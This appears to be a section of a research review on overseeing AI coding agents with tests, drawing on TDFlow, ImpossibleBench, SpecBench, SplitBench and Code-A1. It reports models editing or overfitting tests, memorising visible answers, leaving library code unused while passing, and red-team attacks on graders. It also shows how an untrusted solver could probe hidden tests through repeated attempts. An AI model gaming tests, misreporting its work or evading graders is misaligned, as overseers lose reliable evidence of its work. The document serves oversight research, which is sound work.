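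A weak test writer also leaves more solutions without a usable test. In those cases, Guo and colleagues' system asked a small model to guess, and the guesses caused most of its wrongful rejections. Overseers would do better to mark such solutions as untested and send them to a person or a stronger checker. They should also treat a pass from a single generated test as weak evidence.

Before relying on a trusted model, overseers can try it on old bugs with known repairs. They should measure how many of its tests are valid and how many incorrect repairs those tests reject. The rejection count matters because a model could score well on validity by writing lax tests.

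Neither study used a solver that was trying to deceive, and Guo and colleagues describe the defects in their runs as benign omissions. Some features that limit the harm from bad tests would also help a dishonest solver. In ExecCritic, the solver can submit a repair that fails a test, whether the test is wrong or valid. It also sees the results of up to six checks, and error messages may reveal lines of the hidden test.

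## Experiments with tests written by people

Developers wrote the official tests that scored most of the repairs in the previous section. Tests like these could also guide a solver from the start, but they take people time to write, and people make mistakes in tests too.

### How TDFlow uses human-written tests

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, built a system that repairs existing software by working to a given set of tests. It divides the job among four sub-agents, each a model with one narrow task and a few tools:

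- The explorer reads the issue, the failing tests and the code, then proposes a repair. It can search and view files but can't edit them or run commands.
- The reviser corrects a proposed repair that doesn't fit the files it should change.
- The debugger steps through the program for one failing test and reports why the test failed. TDFlow starts a separate debugger for each failing test.
- The test generator writes tests from the issue if nobody has supplied any.

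After each attempt, TDFlow runs all the tests and sends the debuggers' reports to the explorer, which starts again from the original code. TDFlow allows ten rounds, and if no repair passes every test, it submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking old ones.

Han and colleagues ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 as the solver. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests in the runs without human-written ones.

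| Tests that guided the solver | Resolve rate | Model cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 68.0% | $4.12 |
| Human-written, no debugger | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Human-written | 94.3% | $1.01 |

In the runs with model-written tests, writing the tests cost $1.29 per issue and repairing the code cost $2.83, nearly three times as much as with human-written tests. Han and colleagues think the solver spent much of this on tests that didn't reproduce the bug.

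TDFlow could not run 45 of the 500 issues, and 94.3 percent matches 429 of the other 455. Counting the 45 as failures would lower the rate to 85.8 percent. The 68.0 percent matches 340 of 500 but no whole number out of 455, so the two rates may cover different sets of issues. (The paper's introduction gives 69.8 percent instead of 68.0.)

Good tests weren't enough on their own. Han and colleagues gave the human-written tests for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, to TDFlow and four other systems, all using GPT-4.1. TDFlow resolved 88.8 percent of the issues it could run, and the others resolved between 48 and 61 percent.

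TDFlow also resolved 93.3 percent of the SWE-bench Verified issues for which every model-written test was valid. Han and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether a person or a model writes a test, as long as the test reproduces the bug. That fits the ExecCritic results, where validity also mattered most. But a model probably writes valid tests more often for issues that are easy to understand, and those issues may also be easier to repair.

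### Why 94.3 percent overstates the benefit

SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request (the set of changes a developer submitted to the project) that fixed each issue, so the developers who wrote the tests knew the solution. TDFlow's intended users would write their tests before a fix exists, without that knowledge.

Tests written by people can give away part of the solution. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The official tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A solver can find the name by reading the tests, but if it sees only the issue, it can write a correct repair and still fail them.

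When TDFlow worked from human-written tests, it could revise its repair until it passed the official tests, which were also used to score it. It had not seen the official tests when it worked from model-written ones. The 26-point difference between the two resolve rates therefore combines the benefit of better guidance with the benefit of knowing the scoring tests in advance. Researchers could separate these benefits by guiding the solver with some human-written tests and scoring it with others kept hidden.

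Han and colleagues did check for one way of exploiting known tests. Three trained software engineers inspected the repairs and logs from 800 runs, 300 on SWE-bench Lite and 500 on SWE-bench Verified, for signs such as disabled tests, fixed outputs copied from the tests, and code that runs only during testing. A repair counted as a failure if at least two engineers flagged it, which happened in seven runs, under 1 percent. TDFlow's instructions discouraged such shortcuts, and its software stopped repairs from changing the test folders.

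This low rate suggests that crude shortcuts are rare when the solver isn't trying to hide them. The engineers would have been less likely to notice a repair that looked ordinary and passed every test but failed on other cases. The inspection also doesn't measure how often a solver would succeed if it tried to hide a defect.

### What the human tests cost

The $1.01 per issue covers only the use of models. Developers had already written the tests for their own projects, so Han and colleagues paid nothing for them. Model-written tests raised the cost by $3.11 per issue. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, $3.11 pays for about three minutes, and writing a test for an unfamiliar bug will often take longer. The higher resolve rate could still justify the expense, but these figures don't show that human-written tests are cheaper.

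Older studies that Han and colleagues cite give a rough idea of how much time writing tests first adds. Four teams at IBM and Microsoft that adopted a test-first workflow had up to 90 percent fewer defects and took up to 35 percent longer. In an experiment with 24 professional engineers, the test-first group took 16 percent longer, and its programs passed 18 percent more functional tests. People wrote both the code and the tests in these studies. When a model writes the code, writing the tests could become the largest part of the remaining human work.

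### Approving tests instead of writing them

A person can also settle what a program should do without writing test code. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, uses a model to generate several candidate programs and tests. It shows the person one test at a time and asks whether the test matches their intent, then discards every program that contradicts the answer. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements shared by two lists. The user rejects a test whose expected output contains duplicates, which makes clear that each element should appear only once.

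TiCoder chooses tests that split the candidate programs as evenly as possible. It scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. If two programs pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and either answer from the person will remove at least two programs. If all five behave the same way, the score is zero. This saves the person's time, but it gives the lowest priority to tests on which all the programs make the same mistake, so the method is weakest against the shared blind spots that make a second author less useful.

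Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 people. The study lists nine of them as academics, although *Intent Formalization* describes the participants as professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, one under each of three conditions, with up to 15 minutes per task. Every task had one correct program and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5, and the participant had to find the correct one or say that there was none.

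| What the participant did | Accuracy | Mean time | Mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two tests first | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the expected output for two inputs first | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Approving tests more than doubled accuracy, a statistically significant increase. Supplying outputs also increased accuracy, but not significantly, and the differences in time were not significant either. Both methods significantly reduced the mental load that participants reported.

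One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list that should start at 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. TiCoder then discarded the correct program because it did not return 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might also have approved a test that wrongly expected 3. In another task, though, both proposed tests had wrong expected outputs, and every participant rejected them.

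The study made the job fairly easy because the researchers picked tasks for which the model could write reasonable tests and ensured that each test would remove one or two faulty programs. Real software also needs tests with complicated setups, which are harder to judge quickly.

Fakhoury and colleagues then measured the effect on hundreds of tasks, using the reference solution to answer in place of a person. On the short Python exercises in MBPP, the older model GPT-4-32k was right on its first attempt 67.1 percent of the time. One answer about a test raised this to 81.6 percent, and five answers raised it to 83.7 percent. These are upper limits because the reference solution never gives a wrong answer. Putting all the benchmark's own tests in the prompt gave 80.9 percent, so judging one well-chosen test helped about as much as supplying a whole set. However, TiCoder also ran the candidate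 programs and discarded those that failed, while the model given the tests in its prompt only read them.

People would have to reject some of the proposed tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) used simulated answers and found that the first proposed test matched the intended behaviour on 61 percent of MBPP tasks and 73 percent of HumanEval tasks. On 13 percent of the MBPP tasks, none of the first ten proposed tests matched it.

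### When approval becomes harder

Each TiCoder test gave one input and one output. An assertion can also state a general rule that should hold for every input, such as "the result contains every even number in the list". A reader has to notice what such a rule leaves out. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers judge rules of this kind poorly and are too confident in their judgments. It also describes how a developer who doesn't notice that a rule is incomplete can leave half of the intended behaviour untested.

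Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, replaced tests with a structured English description of the program. Their system, VLP, derives the description from the code, marks lines that may not match the request and asks the user about them. It uses the answers to repair the program.

Eight people took part in the main user study, four of them with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed at first, using VLP, TiCoder or one of two other methods. Participants found VLP less laborious than TiCoder and better for finding mistakes. VLP slowed them down on short tasks but did better on longer ones. Only two people tried each method on each task, so these results are tentative.

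More detailed review also requires more questions. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. In larger trials with simulated users, VLP raised the share of correct programs from 29–73 percent to 65–94 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. The simulated users could consult the reference solution, which a real user wouldn't have.

Yuan and colleagues also examined 394 faults in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. A reader could have noticed 325 of them in the English description. Nearly half of those 325 arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible but wrong choice. For example, a program might silently return a default value when the user wanted an error. A separate test writer, human or model, who reads only the same request also has to guess.

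### How sound the human tests are

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the human-written tests used in many of these experiments. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4 percent of these 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

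In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation, as the Pylint tests did. In 18.8 percent, they checked behaviour that the description didn't request. For example, one problem described a missing solution in a SymPy function that solves equations with remainders. Its tests came from a pull request that fixed three issues with that function, so code that fixed only the described issue could still fail. Another 5.1 percent of the problems had other flaws.

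The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct repairs makes a model fail, so problems with such tests were especially likely to be in the sample. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4 percent of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The selection would also tend to miss tests that are too weak, since weak tests make a problem easier to pass.

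Those 82 problems also help explain TDFlow's results. A solver that can read an overly strict test can satisfy it, but one that sees only the issue will often fail. This could account for as many as 16 points of the 26-point gap between TDFlow's two resolve rates.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. These counts are 27.4 and 34.1 percent of all the public tasks, so they describe the whole public set much better than the 59.4 percent figure describes SWE-bench Verified. They still leave out any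 broken tasks that the filter missed.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. OpenAI's estimate also covers tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers found that the most common fault was tests that check too little, which affected 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent. Weak tests are the greater concern for an overseer because incomplete work can pass them.

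These audits don't measure how often people write bad tests when asked to test a specification. As OpenAI points out, developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. The developer who made the change typically wrote the tests too, so these are often cases of a person testing their own solution. Flaws also remained even though three experts had checked each SWE-bench Verified problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

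The flaws affect the earlier comparisons too. On SWE-bench Pro, feedback from the official tests helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than feedback from tests it wrote itself. Some of that difference may come from arbitrary requirements that appear only in the official tests and that no independent test writer could have guessed.

Direct comparisons don't show a clear advantage for human tests either. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) used four methods to compare human-written tests with tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote while building a program over several weeks. The two groups were comparable on all four.

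*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) drew on a database with about 180,000 test files by coding agents and 25,000 by people. In the human tests, 1.5 percent of assertions were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with 11.6 percent in the agents' tests. The human tests were also less flaky, meaning they were less likely to pass and fail unpredictably on the same code. The agents' tests covered edge cases better. Because the human and agent tests came from different projects or tasks, these comparisons can't show who would write better tests for the same specification.

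### Where human time helps most

No experiment has compared stating intent, approving a list of checks and writing tests when people spend the same amount of time on each. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned study, with no results yet, in which people define the specification and refine the tests while a model writes the code. The available evidence favours stating intent, especially when a request can reasonably be read in more than one way. Unstated requirements caused nearly half of the visible faults in Yuan and colleagues' study, and in the simulated TiCoder trials a single answer about intent brought most of the improvement.

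Approving a list of required checks is probably the next best use of a person's time. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026), a strong model planned the tests and a cheaper model wrote the test code. A person reviewed the work at each step, but no one reviewed the test code. The system deleted any test that still failed on the existing program after a few attempts to fix it. That is reasonable for preserving the behaviour of old software, but on new work it would remove the tests that find faults.

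Sharing the work of testing with an AI may not come naturally. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students mostly either had ChatGPT both come up with the tests and write them, or did both themselves.

Writing all the test code by hand seems the least efficient use of a person's time. TDFlow did almost as well with valid model-written tests as with human ones, and a person who has stated the expected behaviour can leave most of the coding to a model. Writing the test by hand may still be worthwhile for a few requirements whose failure would be very damaging, such as never charging a customer twice.

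The order of the work matters more if the model that proposes the tests is untrusted. A person can reject a bad test on the list, but the model may also leave out a test for self-serving reasons, which is harder to notice. In the payment example, someone could correctly approve every test on the solver's list and never notice that none of them interrupts the connection. Overseers should therefore write down the most important requirements and failure conditions before they see the model's list, then check that the tests cover each one.

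## Experiments that limit the solver's access to the tests

Good tests from a separate author lose much of their value if the solver can edit them or tailor its work to them. Access helps the solver most when it is choosing where to leave a deliberate defect, because it can first look for what the tests miss. Overseers can make the tests read-only, let the solver run them without reading them, or hide them until the work is finished. Each restriction also makes the tests less useful to an honest solver.

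### Tasks that no honest solver can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the task description. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, a changed test might expect 5, or two conflicting tests might expect 4 and 5. Any solution that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate is the rate of illegitimate passes.

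Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests. The researchers kept only the 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks where both the original repair and the unrepaired code failed the changed tests. They then added 103 hard programming-contest problems.

In the main experiment, the models could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 still passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and o3 passed 49 percent. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a single wrong expected value, but only 2.9 percent of the contest problems changed in the same way.

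These rates are far higher than TDFlow's, where engineers flagged under 1 percent of repairs for shortcuts. But TDFlow's tasks had legitimate solutions, and its software stopped the solver from changing the tests.

Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. They measured legitimate performance separately, on the original tasks with unchanged tests.

| Access to the tests | Illegitimate passes | Legitimate performance |
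|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1, 49% for o3 | Baseline |
| Read only | Lower, mainly for models that had edited the tests | Close to the baseline |
| Hidden | Near zero | Below the baseline |

Read-only access reduced cheating more in some models than in others because the models cheated in different ways. On the tasks with conflicting tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79 percent of their illegitimate passes by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, several of which did not change the test files.

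Hiding the tests nearly eliminated illegitimate passes, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Some of the additional failures may have been good solutions, because OpenAI's audit found SWE-bench Verified tests that reject good repairs over details missing from the task description. Hiding tests that follow closely from the specification would probably lower the solve rate less.

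### Instructions, objections and repeated attempts

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Zhong and colleagues used looser instructions on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate of illegitimate passes rose from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent. On the contest problems with conflicting tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent, but o3's rate was still 33 percent. Unlike restricting access, instructions work only if the solver cooperates, so they offer little protection against an untrusted model.

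Another change let the models end the task by asking for human help when they found an error in it. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate of illegitimate passes fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The option reduced legitimate performance only slightly. This suggests that many illegitimate passes came from models that had no accepted way to report a bad test, a problem overseers can easily fix.

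Letting the models submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised the pass rate averaged over all the models from 80 to 83 percent on the original SWE-bench tasks, but also raised the average illegitimate pass rate on those with conflicting tests from 33 to 38 percent.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the tests are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks have tests that contradict the specification. Repeated submissions would then add about 27 passes on the other 900 tasks and 5 illegitimate passes on the 100. If half of the tasks had such tests, repeated submissions would add 15 ordinary passes and 25 illegitimate ones. Feedback is riskier when a weak test writer produces many wrong tests. This calculation treats every pass on an original task as legitimate, but Zhong and colleagues found some cheating on those tasks too.

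The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. The tasks also put unusual pressure on the solver, because it had no legitimate way to pass. The experiment therefore measures how a solver responds to a bad test, not how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

### Tests that the solver can run but not read

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) let agents run a test suite without seeing its code. The agents saw each test's name and whether it had passed. A typical name was "sort arrow moves to clicked column", which states the required behaviour but not how the test checks it.

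The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of interface components. The original used the web framework React, and the new version had to be a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The agents could read and run the original to check any behaviour the instructions left unclear. The original passed all 222 tests in the suite.

The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times without the tests and six times with them. In three of those six runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The instructions for the other three left out this warning and some of the guidance on how to work.

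| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs with unused or missing parts | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs with unused or missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

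The agents passed 170 on average without the tests, while 11 of the 12 runs with the tests passed at least 221. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never ran the suite and passed 161, about the same as without access.

The near-perfect scores didn't always mean that the requested library worked. A test can check an interface component only when an application displays it, so the suite ran on a demonstration app that the agent had built. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into this app, and the corresponding parts of the library were missing or unused. A customer who installed the library would not get the behaviour that had passed the tests.

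Ma and colleagues examined four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. Of the 48 parts across the 12 runs with access, 12 existed but the app didn't use them, and eight were missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no separate library, but described reusable components in its final message.

To confirm which parts were unused, the researchers disabled them one at a time by replacing their working code with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing. They left the rest of the program intact and reran the relevant tests. If the app relied on the library, some tests should fail.

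In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, so the app must have been using its own copy. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change reduced the number of passes from 29 to 17. Disabling each of the 12 parts that the researchers had classed as unused left the number of passes unchanged, while disabling each of three working parts for comparison reduced it.

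This check gives an overseer information that the test score doesn't, and the overseer doesn't have to judge the agent's motives. It works only for parts that exist, and someone must first decide which parts the delivered program should rely on.

Ma and colleagues don't regard this behaviour as cheating. The tests were correct, and a sound library would have passed them. In its other four runs with access, Claude wrote a working library that passed all 222 tests, so feedback can improve the result without this side effect. But the study covered only one task, with three runs per agent in each condition, so it can't show how common the problem is.

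The solver had also written the app that connected the tests to its library, which gave it control over part of the check. In the runs where the solver had no access to the tests, the researchers wrote a small app around each library. A separate test writer could do the same for every submission to test the library directly.

### How the gap grows with the size of the program

Those 222 tests didn't check whether the app used the library. Tests can also miss the connections between features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences on 30 programming tasks. The reference programs for these tasks ranged in size from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000 lines, for an operating-system kernel.

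Each task came with visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combined features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a hidden test combined both in one query. The specification required these combinations, and the reference programs passed both sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed. The difference resembles Sion and April's evaluation gap, but it compares shares of tests passed by one program instead of shares of programs. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so the difference varied mostly with the share of hidden tests passed.

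The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the reference program's size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

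Sion and April found no gap in their three small services, where every final program passed both suites. That fits the trend, though they used different tasks and models.

In one database run, the program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share the information needed for queries that combined features. Such failures and missed edge cases were much more common than deliberate attempts to exploit the tests.

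The most extreme exploit came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One agent produced a program that did no real compiling and relied on memorised answers to the visible tests. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the program with memorised answers because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting among several attempts can therefore favour a bad program even if most attempts are honest.

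Giving agents more steps to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. Showing them tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when the agent could do the work but lacks a signal, and help less when the combinations are too hard for it.

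Zhao and colleagues are too broad in treating any positive gap as "reward hacking", meaning that the agent improves its score without doing what the user wanted. The hidden tests combined features and were probably harder, so an honest solver that had never seen a test could also score lower on them than on the visible tests. Less capable models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of ability at least as well as a focus on the visible tests. Runs without visible tests would have helped to separate these two explanations. Whatever the cause, the gap still shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

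### Hidden tests or a reviewer

Hidden tests are less useful if a reviewer can already recognise the cheating from the code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming-contest problems and made it easy to memorise test cases or edit the test files. They compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files as ways to detect this cheating. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

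That result may not carry over to larger programs. When Zhong and colleagues had models review records of illegitimate passes, the models detected 86 to 89 percent of them on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. In some missed cases, the solver had given a plausible reason for breaking the specification, such as supporting older software. Missing connections between features can also be hard to see in the code, and Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests exposed them by running the program.

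### Running the tests in one place and judging them in another

Tests hidden while the solver works are still vulnerable once testing begins, because the checker usually has to run the solver's code, and that code may interfere with the tests or with the report of their results. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) addressed this with SplitBench, a system that separates running the tests from judging the results.

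SplitBench keeps a test's input and its expected output in different places. In one task, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that it can take every second letter of a word. After the agent finishes, SplitBench copies its changed files into a new, isolated environment, which runs the program on the input "abcdef" and returns the output. A trusted grader outside that environment compares the output with the expected answer, "ace". A false report that the test passed has no effect, because the grader checks the output directly.

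Each group of tests runs in a fresh environment without network access, so one group can't affect the next. The solver has stopped by then and receives no feedback.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Most of the other 22 didn't fit the design, for example because they required the agent to leave a service running or meet a speed target.

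One instance of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each conversion, and a separate instance reviewed it. The reviewers found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67. But they missed at least two serious errors, one of which left an expected answer in the grading code. Houlamy and colleagues believe a careful person would have noticed both.

To test whether the new graders matched the original ones, the researchers had agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then graded the same files with both SplitBench and the original grader. The results agreed in 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons. Of the 18 disagreements, five occurred because the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes, 12 because the agent had changed or added test files, and one because a program's behaviour depended on timing. The agreement figure excludes seven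 attempts that SplitBench couldn't grade because of an error in two of the conversions.

Across two runs of each agent, the pass rate was only slightly lower under SplitBench (517 of 718 attempts, or 72 percent) than under the original arrangement (525 of 718, or 73 percent). The agents worked on each task afresh, so some of this difference may be chance. The original benchmarks also hid their tests from the solver, so these figures measure the effect of the separate grader and tighter environment, not the effect of hiding the tests.

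### What deliberate attacks found

SplitBench is unusual among these studies because its designers also tested it against attackers: Claude Opus 5.5 agents told to get a pass without solving the task. In half of the attempts, the attacker had only a description of SplitBench's design. In the other half, it could also read the code that ran and judged the tests, but not the separate data with the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

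| Outcome | Knew the design | Could also read the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 |
| Because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Because the answers were already public | 7 | 5 |
| By producing the right outputs without doing the requested work | 0 | 3 |
| Because of an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

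The success rate was 16 percent without access to the grading code and 25 percent with it. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the safeguards stopped 41 attempts in the first and 12 in the second. Even so, most of the added successes exploited weak tests, which are easier to find when the attacker can read the grading code.

Houlamy and colleagues also report that SplitBench rejected all 429 attacks in an earlier round, while the original graders accepted 230. SplitBench's result is weak evidence, because the researchers admitted a conversion only once it rejected the attacks written for it. The later attempts are a better test because they targeted finished conversions.

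In those later attempts, weak tests in 34 of the 180 tasks passed work that didn't solve the task. Secure grading can keep a solver from forging a result, but it doesn't add tests that the author left out. For an overseer, the missing test for a payment timeout would be just as dangerous under SplitBench as under an ordinary grader.

### Returning counterexamples instead of tests

SplitBench gives the solver no feedback, which makes honest mistakes harder to repair. An overseer could instead keep the tests secret but return counterexamples, the cases where the program went wrong, as Sion and April's framework does. For the payment service, the solver would learn that a lost reply followed by a retry caused two charges, and that this broke the rule against charging twice. It could then reproduce the fault without seeing the test code or the rest of the suite.

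A counterexample still reveals much of a test, because it includes the input and the broken rule usually implies the expected result. If each failure reveals one test, 20 failures can reveal a whole suite of 20. A solver that fixed only the reported cases might then pass every test but still fail on similar cases.

A solver can also learn about the tests when no counterexample comes back. If it left a defect in its code on purpose, it already knows the code is wrong, so the lack of a counterexample reveals a gap in the tests. An honest solver can't tell whether its code is correct or the tests missed a fault.

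The earlier example of a program with 100 requirements shows how quickly this information can add up. In that example, a solver had a 1 percent chance of getting a chosen defect past tests it couldn't see, and a 63 percent chance of finding a gap if it could read them. Now suppose it learns only whether the whole suite passed, but can try again with a defect in a different requirement. After ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. After 100 attempts, the chance is 63 percent, the same as if it had read the tests.

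Results for individual tests can leak this information much faster, because a single run may reveal something about many requirements. An automatic loop that sends every failure back for repair, without overseers investigating it, also removes the solver's risk of exposure.

Overseers can reduce what the solver learns about the tests by limiting its attempts and changing the inputs between them. For the payment service, the next test might cut the connection at a different moment. Overseers can also give feedback from one set of tests and keep another hidden for the final decision. If the solver fails the final set and learns why, that set is no longer fully hidden, and the next decision needs new tests.

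None of these experiments compared counterexamples, full access and complete hiding on the same tasks. Ma and colleagues propose trying intermediate forms of feedback, such as reporting only the number of failures, limiting how often the solver can run the tests, or giving a verdict only at the end. In their experiment, test names and results alone raised the average from 170 to nearly 222 in the runs that used them. With the same information, agents also passed while leaving parts of the library unused, so hiding only the test code doesn't stop a solver from tailoring its solution to the tests.

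## Training the solver and the test writer as separate models

Most of the experiments so far changed who writes the tests, or who can see them, after the models had finished training. But a model learns its test-writing habits during training. If training rewarded a model for passing its own tests, it may have learned to write easy ones. A fresh instance of that model would have the same habit, even if it never saw the solver's code.

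In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and each attempt gets a score, called a reward. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the systems in this section compare each attempt with others at the same task, so a solver learns nothing from tests that its attempts all pass or all fail.

### Why one model may learn to write easy tests

Suppose one model writes both the payment service and its tests, and earns a point whenever the service passes. It can earn that point by handling timeouts correctly or by leaving timeouts out of the tests, and leaving them out is easier.

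Rewarding the model for faults that its tests find may not solve the problem. Suppose it earns *p* points as the solver, where *p* is the share of tests passed, and half of 1 − *p* as the test writer. Its total is:

*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½ + ½*p*

If a single model writes both the code and the tests, and its reward is highest when every test passes, it can earn that reward by writing easy tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-collusion" and argues that it becomes a danger when the model can see the code as it writes the tests, because it can then choose tests that the code is sure to pass.

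Whether this happens depends on how training assigns rewards. If training scores each test only on the faults it finds, and compares it only with other tests, a weak test gets no credit for the code that passes it. The total in the example matters only if some of the solver's reward goes to the test. Wang and colleagues did not measure self-collusion, because they hid the code from the test writer in their single-model comparison to prevent it.

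The solver and the test writer need opposing rewards as well as separate models. If both earned points when the code passed, both would benefit from easy tests.

### How Code-A1 trains two models

Code-A1 starts with two copies of the same model and trains one as the solver and the other as the test writer. The training set contains 9,688 hard Python questions from the KodCode-V1 dataset, each with a reference solution.

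The solver writes eight solutions to each question. For each solution, the test writer receives the question and the code and writes eight suites of five tests. Code-A1 runs each test's input on the reference solution and discards duplicates and inputs that cause errors. If only the expected answer is wrong, Code-A1 corrects it and keeps the test, but still counts the test as invalid when scoring the test writer.

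Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier solutions to each question failed. Each new failure adds one to a test's count and each pass subtracts one. When the count reaches zero, Code-A1 removes the test.

Let *P*_new be the share of new tests that a solution passes, *P*_old the share of stored tests it passes, and *V* the share of the new tests that were valid as written. The rewards are:

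Solver: ½(*P*_old + *P*_new)

Test writer: α*V* + (1 − α) × ½(*P*_old − *P*_new + 1)

The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. For the solver, *P*_new is an average over the eight suites. If a question has no stored failures yet, the solver's reward is *P*_new, and the test writer's second term becomes (1 − α)(1 − *P*_new).

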